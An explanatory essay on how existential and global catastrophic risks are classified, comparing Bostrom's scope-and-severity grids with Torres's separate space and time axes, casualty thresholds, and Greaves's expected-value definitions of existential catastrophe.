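# Classifying existential risks by scope, severity and type of hazard

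## What is being classified, and by what standard

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early, or will survive but permanently lose most of its potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers any risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not people could later recover from it. Philosophers, natural scientists and policy researchers study the two together, and the dangers they consider include volcanic super-eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, badly programmed machine intelligence and worldwide tyranny.

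Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) argue in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that these dangers are worth studying together, even though they seem to have little in common. One reason is that the dangers share mechanisms. Many disasters would do much of their damage indirectly, by breaking down social order, and several would cool the climate in much the same way. Studying the dangers together also helps people decide where to direct limited money and attention. People who look at one danger at a time tend to focus on whichever has caught the public imagination, or to support a precaution that lowers one risk while raising another. Comparing dangers requires some way of sorting them.

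### Hazards and risks

A hazard is an event, process or actor that could start the damage, such as an earthquake. A risk is the prospect of a bad outcome, such as an earthquake killing thousands in a city of weak buildings. A full description of a risk covers how many people the outcome would affect, how badly it would affect them and how probable it is. Plate tectonics would cause earthquakes even if nobody lived nearby, but as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, earthquakes would do little damage if everyone lived in tents or built far from fault lines and sea shores. One hazard can therefore create many different risks, so classifying hazards does not by itself classify risks.

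Whether something counts as a risk also depends on what people know at the time. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) uses the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because those who ran it had some reason to assign that outcome a probability above zero. On this view, a new calculation can eliminate a risk even if nothing physical has changed.

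### Existential and global catastrophic risks

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any risk that could destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or cause a drastic and lasting loss of its potential. An engineered virus that spread unnoticed for months and then killed nearly everyone it infected would be an example. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) adopts his later wording, which differs in two places. Extinction must now be "premature", and the potential must be for "desirable" development. The first change matters because extinction may come in any case. The brightening Sun will probably end complex life on Earth in roughly a billion years, and physics may rule out thinking beings altogether in the very distant future. The second change requires a value judgement, since people disagree about which futures are desirable.

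The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is also broader than "humanity". Bostrom and Cirkovic estimate that if humans vanished tomorrow, another intelligent species would have about a billion years to evolve, though nothing guarantees that one would. Read literally, the definition might not cover human extinction if such a species followed. Most writers ignore this distinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins use "existential risk" for their purposes to mean extinction risk.

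Bostrom and Cirkovic define a global catastrophic risk only loosely, as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and give figures to show roughly what they mean. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region escaped unharmed. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately leave the range between them vague, saying that they see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Both pairs of figures equate one death with $1 million, but they give no argument for that rate.

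Other writers set the threshold as a share of the world's population. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, quote a definition that requires the deaths of "approximately 10% or more of the global population", or comparable damage. Based on their world population figure of 7.8 billion, that is 780 million deaths, 78 times the 2008 figure. The choice of threshold changes which events count. McLaughlin and Beck (2025), in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, cite an estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, which is well above the 2008 figure but far below a tenth of the population. The 1918 influenza, which Bostrom and Cirkovic list as a past global catastrophe, also falls below the 10 per cent threshold, having killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people.

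| Event | At least 10 million deaths? | At least a tenth of humanity dead? | Permanent loss of humanity's potential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, 2020–2021 | Yes | No (about 0.2%) | No |
| Influenza of 1918 | Yes | No (1–5%) | No |
| Nuclear war between India and Pakistan | Yes, on one model | Yes, on the same model | No, in Bostrom's judgement |
| Impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Possibly |

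Nuclear war is the clearest example of a risk that can be globally catastrophic without being existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one team's estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, mostly because smoke would cause crops to fail, though another team predicts much less smoke and a milder outcome. Even the higher estimate would not make the war existential by Bostrom's standard. In 2002 he said that a war between India and Pakistan would not permanently destroy humanity's prospects, but he counted an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk because its effects might have lasted. An event that killed nobody but stopped all further development for ever would also meet the existential standard. Bostrom and Cirkovic still treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. This is consistent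 because they count as damage any permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life compared with what would otherwise have been possible.

None of the thresholds has become standard, and writers disagree about what to measure as well as where to set the number. Some count deaths, some also count financial losses, and some use a proportion rather than a total. Beard and Torres also quote a definition of catastrophic biological risks that has no numerical threshold and instead requires the disaster to exceed what governments and the private sector together can control. Each measure suits a different purpose, but a threshold such as ten million deaths doesn't mark any particular change in a civilisation. The threshold for existential risk does mark a real difference, between losses that humanity can recover from and losses that it cannot, but nobody can check by counting whether a disaster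 has crossed it. People living in the ruins of a collapsed civilisation would have no sure way of telling whether their descendants would rebuild.

### One asteroid, sorted three ways

Researchers classify risks by three different standards: how bad the outcome would be, what would cause it, and how the harm would unfold. Much confusion comes from mixing these up. An asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that left the Chicxulub crater in Mexico 66 million years ago, is grouped with different risks under each standard.

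Classified by outcome, a large asteroid impact is an existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic, summarising a chapter by the astronomer William Napier, give such an impact a good chance of ending the human species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite work arguing that some populations would survive, but the impact would still count as existential under the rule Bostrom applies to nuclear war, which requires only that nobody can be sure humanity would survive. Outcomes vary with the asteroid's size, however, so a scheme based on outcomes cannot put all asteroid impacts in one category. An impactor of one or two kilometres would disrupt civilisation, and smaller ones could still cause a global catastrophe, depending on their speed, angle, composition and point of impact. The risk analyst Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, would start worrying about global consequences at 100 metres.

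Classifying the asteroid by cause looks simple. Whatever its diameter, it is a natural hazard, like a super-eruption or an exploding star, because nobody made or aimed it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put it among the "exogenous" risks, those broadly unrelated to human activity.

Classifying risks by how the harm unfolds puts an asteroid impact in the same group as nuclear war. The impact throws dust into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight and cools the climate. Crops fail, and hunger spreads to countries that the blast never touched. A super-eruption has the same effect through ash and aerosols, and burning cities would have it through soot. Writers who classify risks this way also consider vulnerability (the weaknesses that let a hazard do harm) and exposure (the people or systems in its way).

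The three ways of sorting risks point to different remedies. Someone who sorts them by cause will want telescopes and a means of deflecting asteroids, which are no use against a volcano. Someone who sorts them by how the harm unfolds will want larger food stores, which would help after an eruption, an impact or a nuclear war. The world held about two months' supply of grain when Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote, and a super-eruption might spoil several growing seasons.

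The main schemes appeared over about twenty-five years. John Leslie's *The End of the World* came out in 1996, Bostrom's first paper in 2002, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection in 2008. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) then presented a revised scheme as an improvement. Émile Torres published a scheme based on agents in 2016. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues, and separately Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, turned to how catastrophes unfold. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg turned to the defences against them in 2020. The later schemes have not displaced the earlier ones, and Beard and Torres note that many scholars move between the approaches without feeling that they have changed their minds.

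### Qualitative categories and how to test them

Bostrom described his 2002 scheme as a set of "qualitatively distinct" types, and most later schemes have also been called qualitative. Their categories mark differences of kind in ordinary words, such as "local" and "global" or "endurable" and "terminal", and risks are classified without being scored. The classification does not use probability, though Bostrom and Cirkovic remark that one could add it as a third axis to their two-axis diagram.

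Bostrom and Cirkovic worked without numbers because limiting the scheme to measurable risks, which they call "misplaced scientism", would leave out many of the largest. Astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate fairly well how often asteroids strike, but there is no comparable record for estimating the chance of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next ten years, or of a global totalitarian regime before the century ends.

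The drawback is that a category can hold risks of very different likelihood, and a risk can become much less likely without changing category. In 2002 Bostrom estimated that a body a kilometre or more across hits Earth about once every half a million years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have since traced the paths of 95 per cent of the asteroids in that class, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the chance of an impact in the coming century as 1 in 120,000. The estimate has fallen by a factor of 24, but the impact of a very large asteroid is still classified as an existential risk.

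One of four tests for any such set of categories is whether they are exclusive, so that each risk falls into only one. Bostrom and Cirkovic divide their book into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts, but admit that they do this for convenience and that where they place a risk is often fairly arbitrary. They observe that famine was once caused mainly by drought and now tends to follow from market failure, war and social breakdown, so it has moved from the first category towards the other two.

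Another test is whether the categories cover every case. Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden extinction scenarios includes "something unforeseen", because nobody should feel confident of having thought of everything. This entry makes the list complete but doesn't help anyone identify a particular hazard.

It also matters whether two people using the same scheme would classify risks the same way, and the record on this is poor. Baum (2009), reviewing *Global Catastrophic Risks*, took its threshold to be roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. McLaughlin and Beck, working from the same passage, describe a range that begins at 10,000 deaths, a figure the book gives as an example of what does not qualify. Loose wording can even make it unclear whether an event has happened at all. The World Economic Forum's 2007 survey of global risks asked respondents about chronic disease in rich countries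 and defined the danger partly as obesity and diabetes becoming "widespread", which by most standards they already were. Bostrom and Cirkovic doubt that anyone could tell, even afterwards, whether this event had occurred.

Experts who build their own lists differ more. The literature review *What could go wrong?* describes one team that sorted 153 possible crises into six classes and a United Nations report that sorted ten hazards into four. The team classed war between states as a political crisis, while the report classed it as a social hazard and put nuclear weapons separately under technology. These differences are weaker evidence of unreliability, because the two groups had different aims and neither was using the other's scheme.

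The last test is whether the sorting changes a decision. Calling a risk existential clearly does so in one respect, because any precaution has to be in place before the first occurrence. Societies have learned to handle earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents largely by suffering them and doing better the next time, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe. The label does not settle how much to spend on the precaution. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than one humanity survives depends "very sensitively" on disputed questions of value, above all on how much weight the lives of possible future people deserve.

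## Scope: how many people, and for how many generations

Bostrom's grid sorts risks by scope (how many people an outcome would affect) and severity (how badly it would affect them). The scope axis originally had three population sizes. The 2008 and 2013 revisions each added a row for future generations, and the main dispute about the axis is whether it should include time.

### Three versions of the grid

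In 2002 Bostrom distinguished three levels of scope and two of severity. An "endurable" harm is one that people can recover from or find ways to live with, while a "terminal" harm kills them or permanently cripples their lives. Combining the levels gives six categories, and Bostrom gives an example of each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
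| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death |

Bostrom originally wrote "Death" in the personal terminal cell of his grid, but a later web version of the paper has "fatal car crash" instead. The later example is better because everyone dies, and a risk is something that might not happen.

One event can fall into several cells, depending on which population is considered. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but could be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. Anyone using the grid therefore has to specify a population before choosing a row.

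The top row of the 2002 grid was its weak point. Bostrom defined a global risk as one that affects "the whole of humankind (and our successors)", but he put passing harms such as a worldwide recession in the same row as permanent ones. Ageing, for example, affects everyone and kills most people who don't die of something else first. The 2002 paper measures severity by the effect on each individual, so ageing counts as both global and terminal. Read literally, the grid makes ageing an existential risk, although humanity has always lived with it.

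In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic added a trans-generational row, for harms that affect everyone now alive and every generation that could follow. They moved existential risks into the new row and left "Ageing?" in the global terminal cell. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that ageing was the reason for the change. Bostrom and Cirkovic also added a column for imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair, which brought the number of cells to twelve.

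The extra row solved only part of the problem. Unless someone finds a cure, ageing will affect every future generation, so the 2008 definition would put it in the same cell as human extinction. The row was also too strict for harms that last a long time and then end. A dark age of five hundred years would not affect all the generations to come, so it would fall in the global row, even though it would outlast anything else there.

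Bostrom dealt with both difficulties in 2013. He redefined "trans-generational" to mean affecting humanity for numerous generations, so that the row now covered the long dark age, and he added a pan-generational row for harms that affect all, or almost all, future generations. Existential risks moved up again, to the cell for pan-generational scope and the worst severity, now called "crushing". Ageing is in the same row but counts as endurable, because Bostrom now measured severity by the effect on the population as a whole, and a population can continue indefinitely while its members grow old and die.

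| Level of scope | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | One person | One person | One person |
| Local | Shown by example only | Shown by example only | A region or a distinct group |
| Global | All of humankind and its successors | A large part of humanity | All of humanity or a large part |
| Trans-generational | No such row | Everyone alive and all possible future generations | Humanity for numerous generations |
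| Pan-generational | No such row | No such row | All, or almost all, future generations |

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objected that if the damage has to be permanent, a civilisation could be crippled for billions of years and still not have suffered an existential catastrophe, provided it eventually recovered. The words "almost all" allow the pan-generational row to include that case, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk still includes the word "permanent", so the row and the definition do not quite match.

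The 2013 grid also leaves unclear what has to last for a harm to count as pan-generational. It treats the loss of one species of beetle as an imperceptible pan-generational harm, but puts the destruction of one original Picasso a row lower, even though the painting is no more likely to return than the beetle. Perhaps Bostrom assumed that people would eventually stop missing the painting. If so, the row records how long a loss matters to anyone, which can be much shorter than the loss itself.

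### Torres's separate axes for space and time

Torres objects that the axis mixes two kinds of category. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how widely a harm spreads at one time, whereas "trans-generational" describes both how widely it spreads and how long it lasts. Listing them as alternatives implies that a harm to one person or one place cannot last for generations.

Torres's counterexample to the 2008 grid is a survivable germline mutation, a change in egg or sperm cells that children can inherit. At a given moment it may affect only one person, but over time it can affect many of that person's descendants. Its effects last too long for the personal row, and the trans-generational row covers only harms to all of humanity. The grid therefore cannot distinguish it from a somatic mutation, which occurs in other cells of the body. A somatic mutation may cause a survivable cancer in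 the person who has it, but children cannot inherit it.

Torres therefore splits scope into how many people an outcome affects at a given moment and how many it affects over time. Spatial scope is personal, local or global. Temporal scope is either "generational", meaning within one generation or a few, or "transgenerational", which Torres uses for roughly permanent harms. Severity remains a separate axis with two levels, and "terminal" now has its dictionary sense of an end.

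| Case | Spatial scope | Temporal scope | Severity | Row in the 2013 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Global | Generational | Terminal | Pan-generational |
| Survivable heritable mutation | Personal | Transgenerational | Endurable | No clear fit |
| Volcanic winter after the Toba eruption | Global | Generational | Endurable | Global |
| Loss of the Maldives to the sea | Local | Transgenerational | Depends on the population | Local |

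The Toba super-eruption caused a volcanic winter that Torres estimates lasted six to ten years. Its effects were global but lasted less than a generation, and people survived. Both schemes can classify it easily.

The Maldives are the best example of why a separate time axis is needed. If rising seas covered the islands, the loss would be local and permanent. It would be endurable for islanders who moved, since they could rebuild their lives elsewhere, but the country as a place would be gone. Superstorm Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, was also local and endurable, but the city recovered. Both belong in the local row of Bostrom's grid, which has no way to show that only the Maldives' loss would be permanent.

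Torres's treatment of ageing is less convincing. Torres classes ageing as generational because it kills every individual without killing the population. But the mutation counts as transgenerational because parents pass it to their children, and they pass on the tendency to age in the same way. Over a thousand years, ageing also affects everyone. The temporal axis therefore measures duration for the mutation, but for ageing it has to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to the population. Bostrom's 2013 revision puts that distinction on the severity axis, where it fits better.

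Torres's scheme has only two levels of time, which also causes trouble. Torres sets the pan-generational row aside in a footnote and directs the objection at the 2008 grid. As a result, while the five-hundred-year dark age has a place in the 2013 version, it has no natural place in Torres's, because it lasts for more than a few generations but isn't permanent. The classification of the Hiroshima bombing's effects also shifts. In January 2015 Torres called them transgenerational because several generations had dealt with them. Two weeks later Torres published the scheme, which reserves that word for something like permanence and so would make the same effects generational.

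### The case for a single axis

A defender of Bostrom's axis could reply that it measures only the number of people affected, whenever they live. In 2013 Bostrom assumed for simplicity that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs. On that assumption, a person harmed in five centuries counts as much as a person harmed today. A mutation with three carriers in each of forty generations would then affect 120 people and belong in the local row, with other harms to a distinct group, even though those people are spread over a thousand years.

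This reply gives the mutation a cell, but it does not keep the rows in order of how many people are affected. Suppose pollution harmed a region of 100 million people for a hundred generations. It would affect 10 billion people, more than are alive today, but it would still be local, because Bostrom's two upper rows are only for harms to humanity as a whole. A brief global harm would rank above it while affecting fewer people. The axis is therefore not a pure headcount, even if that was the intention.

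A better defence is that Bostrom drew the grid in 2002 to separate existential risks from everything else, and the rest of the paper is about that one cell. An existential catastrophe is both worldwide and permanent by definition, so a single row at the top can represent both features. Torres's proposed definition, a catastrophe that is "spatially global, temporally transgenerational, and terminal in intensity", picks out much the same events. Separating space from time helps mainly with smaller dangers, which were never Bostrom's subject. The defence works less well for the 2008 version, because Bostrom and Cirkovic also used that grid to define global catastrophic risks, which include temporary harms as well as permanent ones.

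A third axis also makes the scheme harder to use. Three levels each of space, time and severity would produce 27 cells, compared with 15 in the 2013 grid. Torres reduces this to 12 by using only two levels of time and omitting the imperceptible column. The diagram is also harder to draw, because time takes the axis that could have shown probability. Torres suggests showing probability by varying the transparency of the dots instead.

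Users would also lose a simple ranking. In the 2013 grid, risks of equal probability become more serious towards the upper right. If space and time were separate, the scheme would not determine whether the permanent loss of one country is worse than a decade of hunger across the world. It may be more honest to leave that question open, since it is difficult and a single axis fixes the answer without argument. But users would have to judge each case themselves, and duration is often the hardest thing to predict. Two experts who agree that an eruption would cool the whole planet may disagree about whether civilisation would need ten years or three hundred to recover.

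Another approach is to describe each risk under separate headings instead of assigning it to a cell in a grid. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment does this for building projects, listing spatial extent, intensity, duration and reversibility as distinct criteria. Torres's time axis combines duration and reversibility, although damage can be both long-lasting and reversible, as when a forest takes four centuries to grow back. Separate headings preserve more information than any grid and suit an official examining one project, but they are less useful for seeing at a glance which of fifty dangers are of the same kind.

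Writers who keep the single axis can still use it differently. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, adapted Bostrom's grid because they consider numerical probabilities too ambiguous for ranking existential risks. They reserve "pan-generational" for human extinction, whereas Bostrom also uses it for a collapse from which the survivors' descendants never recover.

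### How much of the world is "global"?

The 2002 definition requires a global risk to affect the whole of humankind, and few disasters would meet it. Even one of Bostrom's own examples, a world war fought with conventional weapons, could leave many remote communities unaffected. The later versions require only that the risk affect "a large part" of humanity, but do not give a proportion.

Bostrom and Cirkovic use "global" even more loosely in their list of past global catastrophes. The list includes the An Shi Rebellion of 756–763, the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–1864 and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, all in China, because each killed more than 10 million people. These events would look local under the 2013 definitions, in which "local" covers harm to a geographical region. The list also includes the Nazi genocides, while the grid in the same chapter gives genocide as its example of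 a local terminal risk. Both can be right if most genocides kill fewer than 10 million people, but then a risk's row in the grid depends on the number of deaths rather than the share of humanity affected.

Counting deaths and counting people affected can give opposite results. The 2008 example of a global imperceptible harm is warming of a thousandth of a degree, which would affect everyone and kill almost nobody. The Taiping Rebellion killed millions but did not affect most countries. The grid's definitions are based on the number of people affected, while the numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe are based on deaths or money, so a risk can meet one standard without meeting the other.

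Bostrom's 2002 paper counts only people whom the event affects "directly", so it describes a war between India and Pakistan as a local terminal risk for the cities most likely to be targeted. But most of the deaths could come from failed harvests far from the fighting, and if those deaths count, the war is a global risk. The later definitions omit "directly", which makes better sense when so much of the damage is indirect.

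For existential risks, the exact share of people affected matters less than whether those who escape could restore what the others lost. A permanent worldwide tyranny would belong to the same class of disaster even if one small island escaped it. But if the islanders could later free everyone else, the tyranny would not have been permanent.

Some critics think the whole axis draws attention to the wrong place. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom is too attached to his own criteria for what counts as existential and that the field neglects a large body of work on the history and prevention of genocide. As evidence of existing research that his terms miss, it cites a search of the JSTOR database that found 66,809 results for "human extinction" and 43,926 for "genocide", but little more than a hundred for "existential risk". These figures show that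 the term "existential risk" is rare, but they are weaker evidence of neglect, because a word search also picks up works that mention a subject in passing.

Bostrom could answer that "local" describes the size of a group, not the importance of its fate. His grid already classes genocide as terminal for the people who suffer it. But this answer does not resolve the complaint about neglect, because a scheme that reserves its top cell for harm to all humanity gives researchers no reason to study the cells below, even where past cases in those cells might explain how whole peoples have come to an end.

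### Single events and accumulated harm

The grid gives a fatal car crash as an example of a personal risk. But road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so within ten years they pass the 10 million deaths that would make a pandemic a global catastrophe. Whether they count as one global harm or millions of personal ones depends on whether we add them together. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that their list of past catastrophes could include innumerable others, depending on how one divides up misfortunes and chronic conditions.

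They do not require a single event. Their list includes the deaths of Native Americans from smallpox and other diseases after Europeans arrived, which occurred in many separate epidemics over a long period. These epidemics were linked because colonists brought the diseases and each outbreak could start the next. By contrast, a crash in Lima does not make a crash in Oslo more likely. It would be reasonable to count harms together when one leads to another or when they have a common source.

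Under that rule, climate change is a single risk even though each contribution to it is tiny. A thousand increases of a thousandth of a degree make a full degree, so imperceptible harms can add up to a serious one without any single increase making the difference. The rule is still loose, because road deaths also have common causes, such as speed and alcohol, and a transport minister has good reason to add them up. It is also unclear whether ageing should count as one risk, since it consists of billions of separate deaths with a shared biological origin.

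An existential catastrophe can happen without a distinct event. The existential risks in Bostrom's 2002 paper include futures in which a civilisation loses what people value "gradually but irrevocably". Small harms that accumulate into a permanent loss therefore qualify, even if nobody could say when the catastrophe happened.

### Which population has to survive

A pan-generational harm affects all future generations, but the definition must specify whose generations count. Bostrom uses the broad phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. Our descendants might change so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, and this need not be a disaster.

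Torres tests the alternative definitions with two hypothetical cases. In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species. If existential risk means the end of *Homo sapiens*, this counts as an existential catastrophe even though the outcome is good. In the second, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and its successors become vastly more intelligent than humans, kill everyone, then settle the cosmos and flourish. This is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2002 definition, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled a great deal of its potential.

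Torres tentatively proposes defining the population as the people alive now and any future population we care about. This gives the expected result in both cases, but it makes scope depend on values. People who disagree about which successors deserve concern will disagree about how many generations a disaster affects. The word "desirable" in Bostrom's later definition has a similar consequence, and he remarks that a successor species might be intelligent but lack the qualities we have reason to value.

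### Cosmic scope

Bostrom's 2013 diagram has another label, "(cosmic)", above the pan-generational row. Bostrom and Cirkovic had already written "(Cosmic?)" at the top of the axis in 2008. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom explains that some pan-generational risks might, besides ending or ruining the human future, prevent intelligent or self-aware beings from arising anywhere in our future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal sent from here at the speed of light could reach.

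The 2002 paper contains a possible example, though Bostrom lists it there only as a way humanity could die out. Some physicists have speculated that empty space might be only temporarily stable, and that an accelerator experiment could tip it into a lower energy state. This would create a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and tore apart all matter in its path. Current theory makes this outcome seem impossible, and cosmic rays already collide at higher energies than present accelerators reach. If it did happen, the damage would extend far beyond Earth, whereas an asteroid that killed every human would leave other planets unchanged.

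The region at stake is enormous but limited, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Bostrom's calculations use a maximum reachable distance of 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15 billion light years. The cosmic row adds to the pan-generational one only if other intelligent life would have arisen in that region, since otherwise destroying it would eliminate no more minds than the loss of humanity and its descendants. Astronomers don't know whether such life would have arisen. If many civilisations would have, human extinction could be a small part of the loss.

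Torres's division of the axis makes this row easier to describe. A cosmic disaster would last no longer than human extinction, which is already permanent, but it would cover more space and affect beings who have no connection with humanity. Bostrom mentions the row as a conceptual possibility but does not explore it.

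## Severity: from recoverable harm to permanent loss

The 2013 version of Bostrom's grid has three levels of severity. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin people's quality of life. A crushing harm, which Bostrom earlier called terminal, kills people or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life.

The worst level of severity includes outcomes that people survive. In 2002 Bostrom listed death, permanent severe brain injury, a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement as terminal outcomes for one person. A prisoner may live for fifty years after the trial, but the sentence is terminal because it permanently rules out the life the prisoner hoped to lead.

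Severity depends on how deep a harm is and how long it lasts. A harm reaches the worst level only if it is fatal, or if it is both drastic and permanent.

| Harm to one person | Drastic? | Permanent? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing one hair | No | Perhaps | Imperceptible |
| Losing a finger | No | Yes | Endurable |
| Ten years in a brutal prison | Yes | No | Endurable in 2002, unclear in 2013 |
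| Life in a brutal prison | Yes | Yes | Terminal or crushing |

The ten-year prison sentence is hard to classify because the 2013 wording leaves a gap between endurable and crushing harms. Such a sentence might completely ruin someone's quality of life while it lasted, which would make it too severe to be endurable, but it isn't permanent enough to be crushing. The 2002 wording has no such gap because it counts any harm as endurable if people can recover from it or find ways of coping.

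The two versions also measure harm against different standards. In 2002 a terminal harm had to cripple people's potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to", but by 2013 the standard was quality of life. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, which Bostrom uses as an example of an existential catastrophe, shows why the difference matters. Its rulers condition people to want the lives they have, which leaves few of them with frustrated aspirations. The harm is slight when judged by what each person wants, so the outcome is existential only because it permanently limits what humanity as a whole could become.

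### Torres's objections to the levels

Torres uses "terminal" in its dictionary sense and finds it odd that someone could survive a terminal outcome. If people can live with a terminal harm for decades, "endurable" and "terminal" are not mutually exclusive. Torres therefore counts everything short of death or extinction as endurable. This objection to the word is fair, and using "crushing" instead avoids the problem.

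A drawback of Torres's own definition is that "endurable" has to cover everything from a lost hair to permanent slavery. Torres first proposed limiting existential risk to extinction, but later saw reasons to include the worst permanent disasters that people survive. A permanent world tyranny, for example, could rule out a worthwhile future as completely as extinction would. To include such a tyranny but exclude milder permanent harms, Torres needs a dividing line within the endurable category, which Bostrom's "crushing" level already provides.

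Torres also argues that an imperceptible harm is a very small endurable harm, so the two should not have separate columns. This is right if "endurable" means only that people can cope, since anyone can cope with losing a hair, but not under the 2013 definition, which requires an endurable harm to be significant. The line between the two levels is still a matter of degree, and Bostrom could have drawn several more like it.

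Torres also complains that the 2008 definition of existential risk counts permanence twice. A harm that affects every future generation is already permanent, so requiring it to reduce quality of life permanently seems unnecessary. But the severity levels also have to work for smaller populations, where the word "permanent" distinguishes a life sentence from a month in prison. The word is useful even for harms to all generations. Suppose a war ruined lives everywhere for fifty years and left every later generation with a slightly higher rate of cancer. The war would affect all generations, but its drastic effects would end. Requiring the drastic effects themselves to be permanent excludes this war from the existential category.

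### Why permanence is hard to recognise

Bostrom classes a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, but a similar empire that ruled the world forever would be an existential catastrophe. On the day they took power, the two regimes could be identical, with the same laws, prisons and victims, so nobody could tell by observation which one would last.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several definitions that handle this problem differently. One defines an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. By that definition, people living under a new dictatorship could never be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall.

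A definition based on results can also include ordinary events. Helping a stranger across a road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born. A century later, one of those people might found a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little strange to call helping the stranger an existential catastrophe, but sees no obvious practical problem, since nobody could have predicted the result.

The alternative is to use expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if:

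E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value before the event C, and E(V | C) is its expected value given that C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. C therefore has to destroy a large share of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests that α could be 90 per cent but also considers 50 per cent reasonable.

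Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 before a dictator takes over the world, and extinction would reduce it to 0. Suppose also that the future would be worth 5 if the dictatorship were permanent and 95 if it eventually fell. Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe then depends on how likely the regime is to last.

| Chance that the regime is permanent | Expected value after the takeover | Loss | Existential if α is 50%? | Existential if α is 90%? |
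|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59 | 41 | No | No |
| 80% | 23 | 77 | Yes | No |
| 99% | 5.9 | 94.1 | Yes | Yes |

People could apply this test on the day of the takeover if they could estimate the probabilities. But a regime that seemed certain to last would count as an existential catastrophe even if it fell after ten years. Humanity could then recover from an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom's definition rules out.

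The formula also gives a strange result when people learn about a disaster late. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses artificial intelligence to make itself permanent but keeps this secret. Everyone outside the inner circle has good reason to hope for a successful revolt. If they later discover that the dictatorship is permanent, the expected value of the future drops sharply, so the formula classes the discovery as an existential catastrophe, even though it only reveals something that has already happened.

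Greaves prefers to solve the problem by replacing ordinary conditional probability with an operation called imaging, which changes probabilities only to reflect what an event would cause. Discovering that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so under imaging the discovery doesn't change the probability that it is. Another solution is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The chance of recovery fell when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery did not reduce it further. However, it is hard to decide which theory should supply the chances, since biology, psychology and social science describe the world at different levels.

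*Endgame Philosophy* calls the existential threshold too high to be a useful measure, partly because permanence is uncertain. It argues that only an event that left nobody alive to measure it would qualify. Extinction would leave nobody to confirm it, and nobody could be completely certain that a tyranny was permanent. But people often judge that something is permanent before they can confirm it. A doctor can call a spinal injury permanent while the patient is still alive, because doctors know something about how spines heal. As Greaves points out, preventing a takeover that would probably be permanent reduces existential risk even under the definition based on results.

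### When would a collapse be permanent?

No worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so there are no past cases to show whether the damage would be permanent. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, for example after a nuclear war. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent therefore has to explain what would prevent recovery.

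Suppose a war killed most people and left the rest farming at subsistence level. A lack of resources might hinder their recovery. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that industrial society may already have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract. This would slow recovery, but would prevent it only if the survivors had no substitutes. They could burn wood and reuse metal from the ruins, and Bostrom notes that surviving records of past technology would also help.

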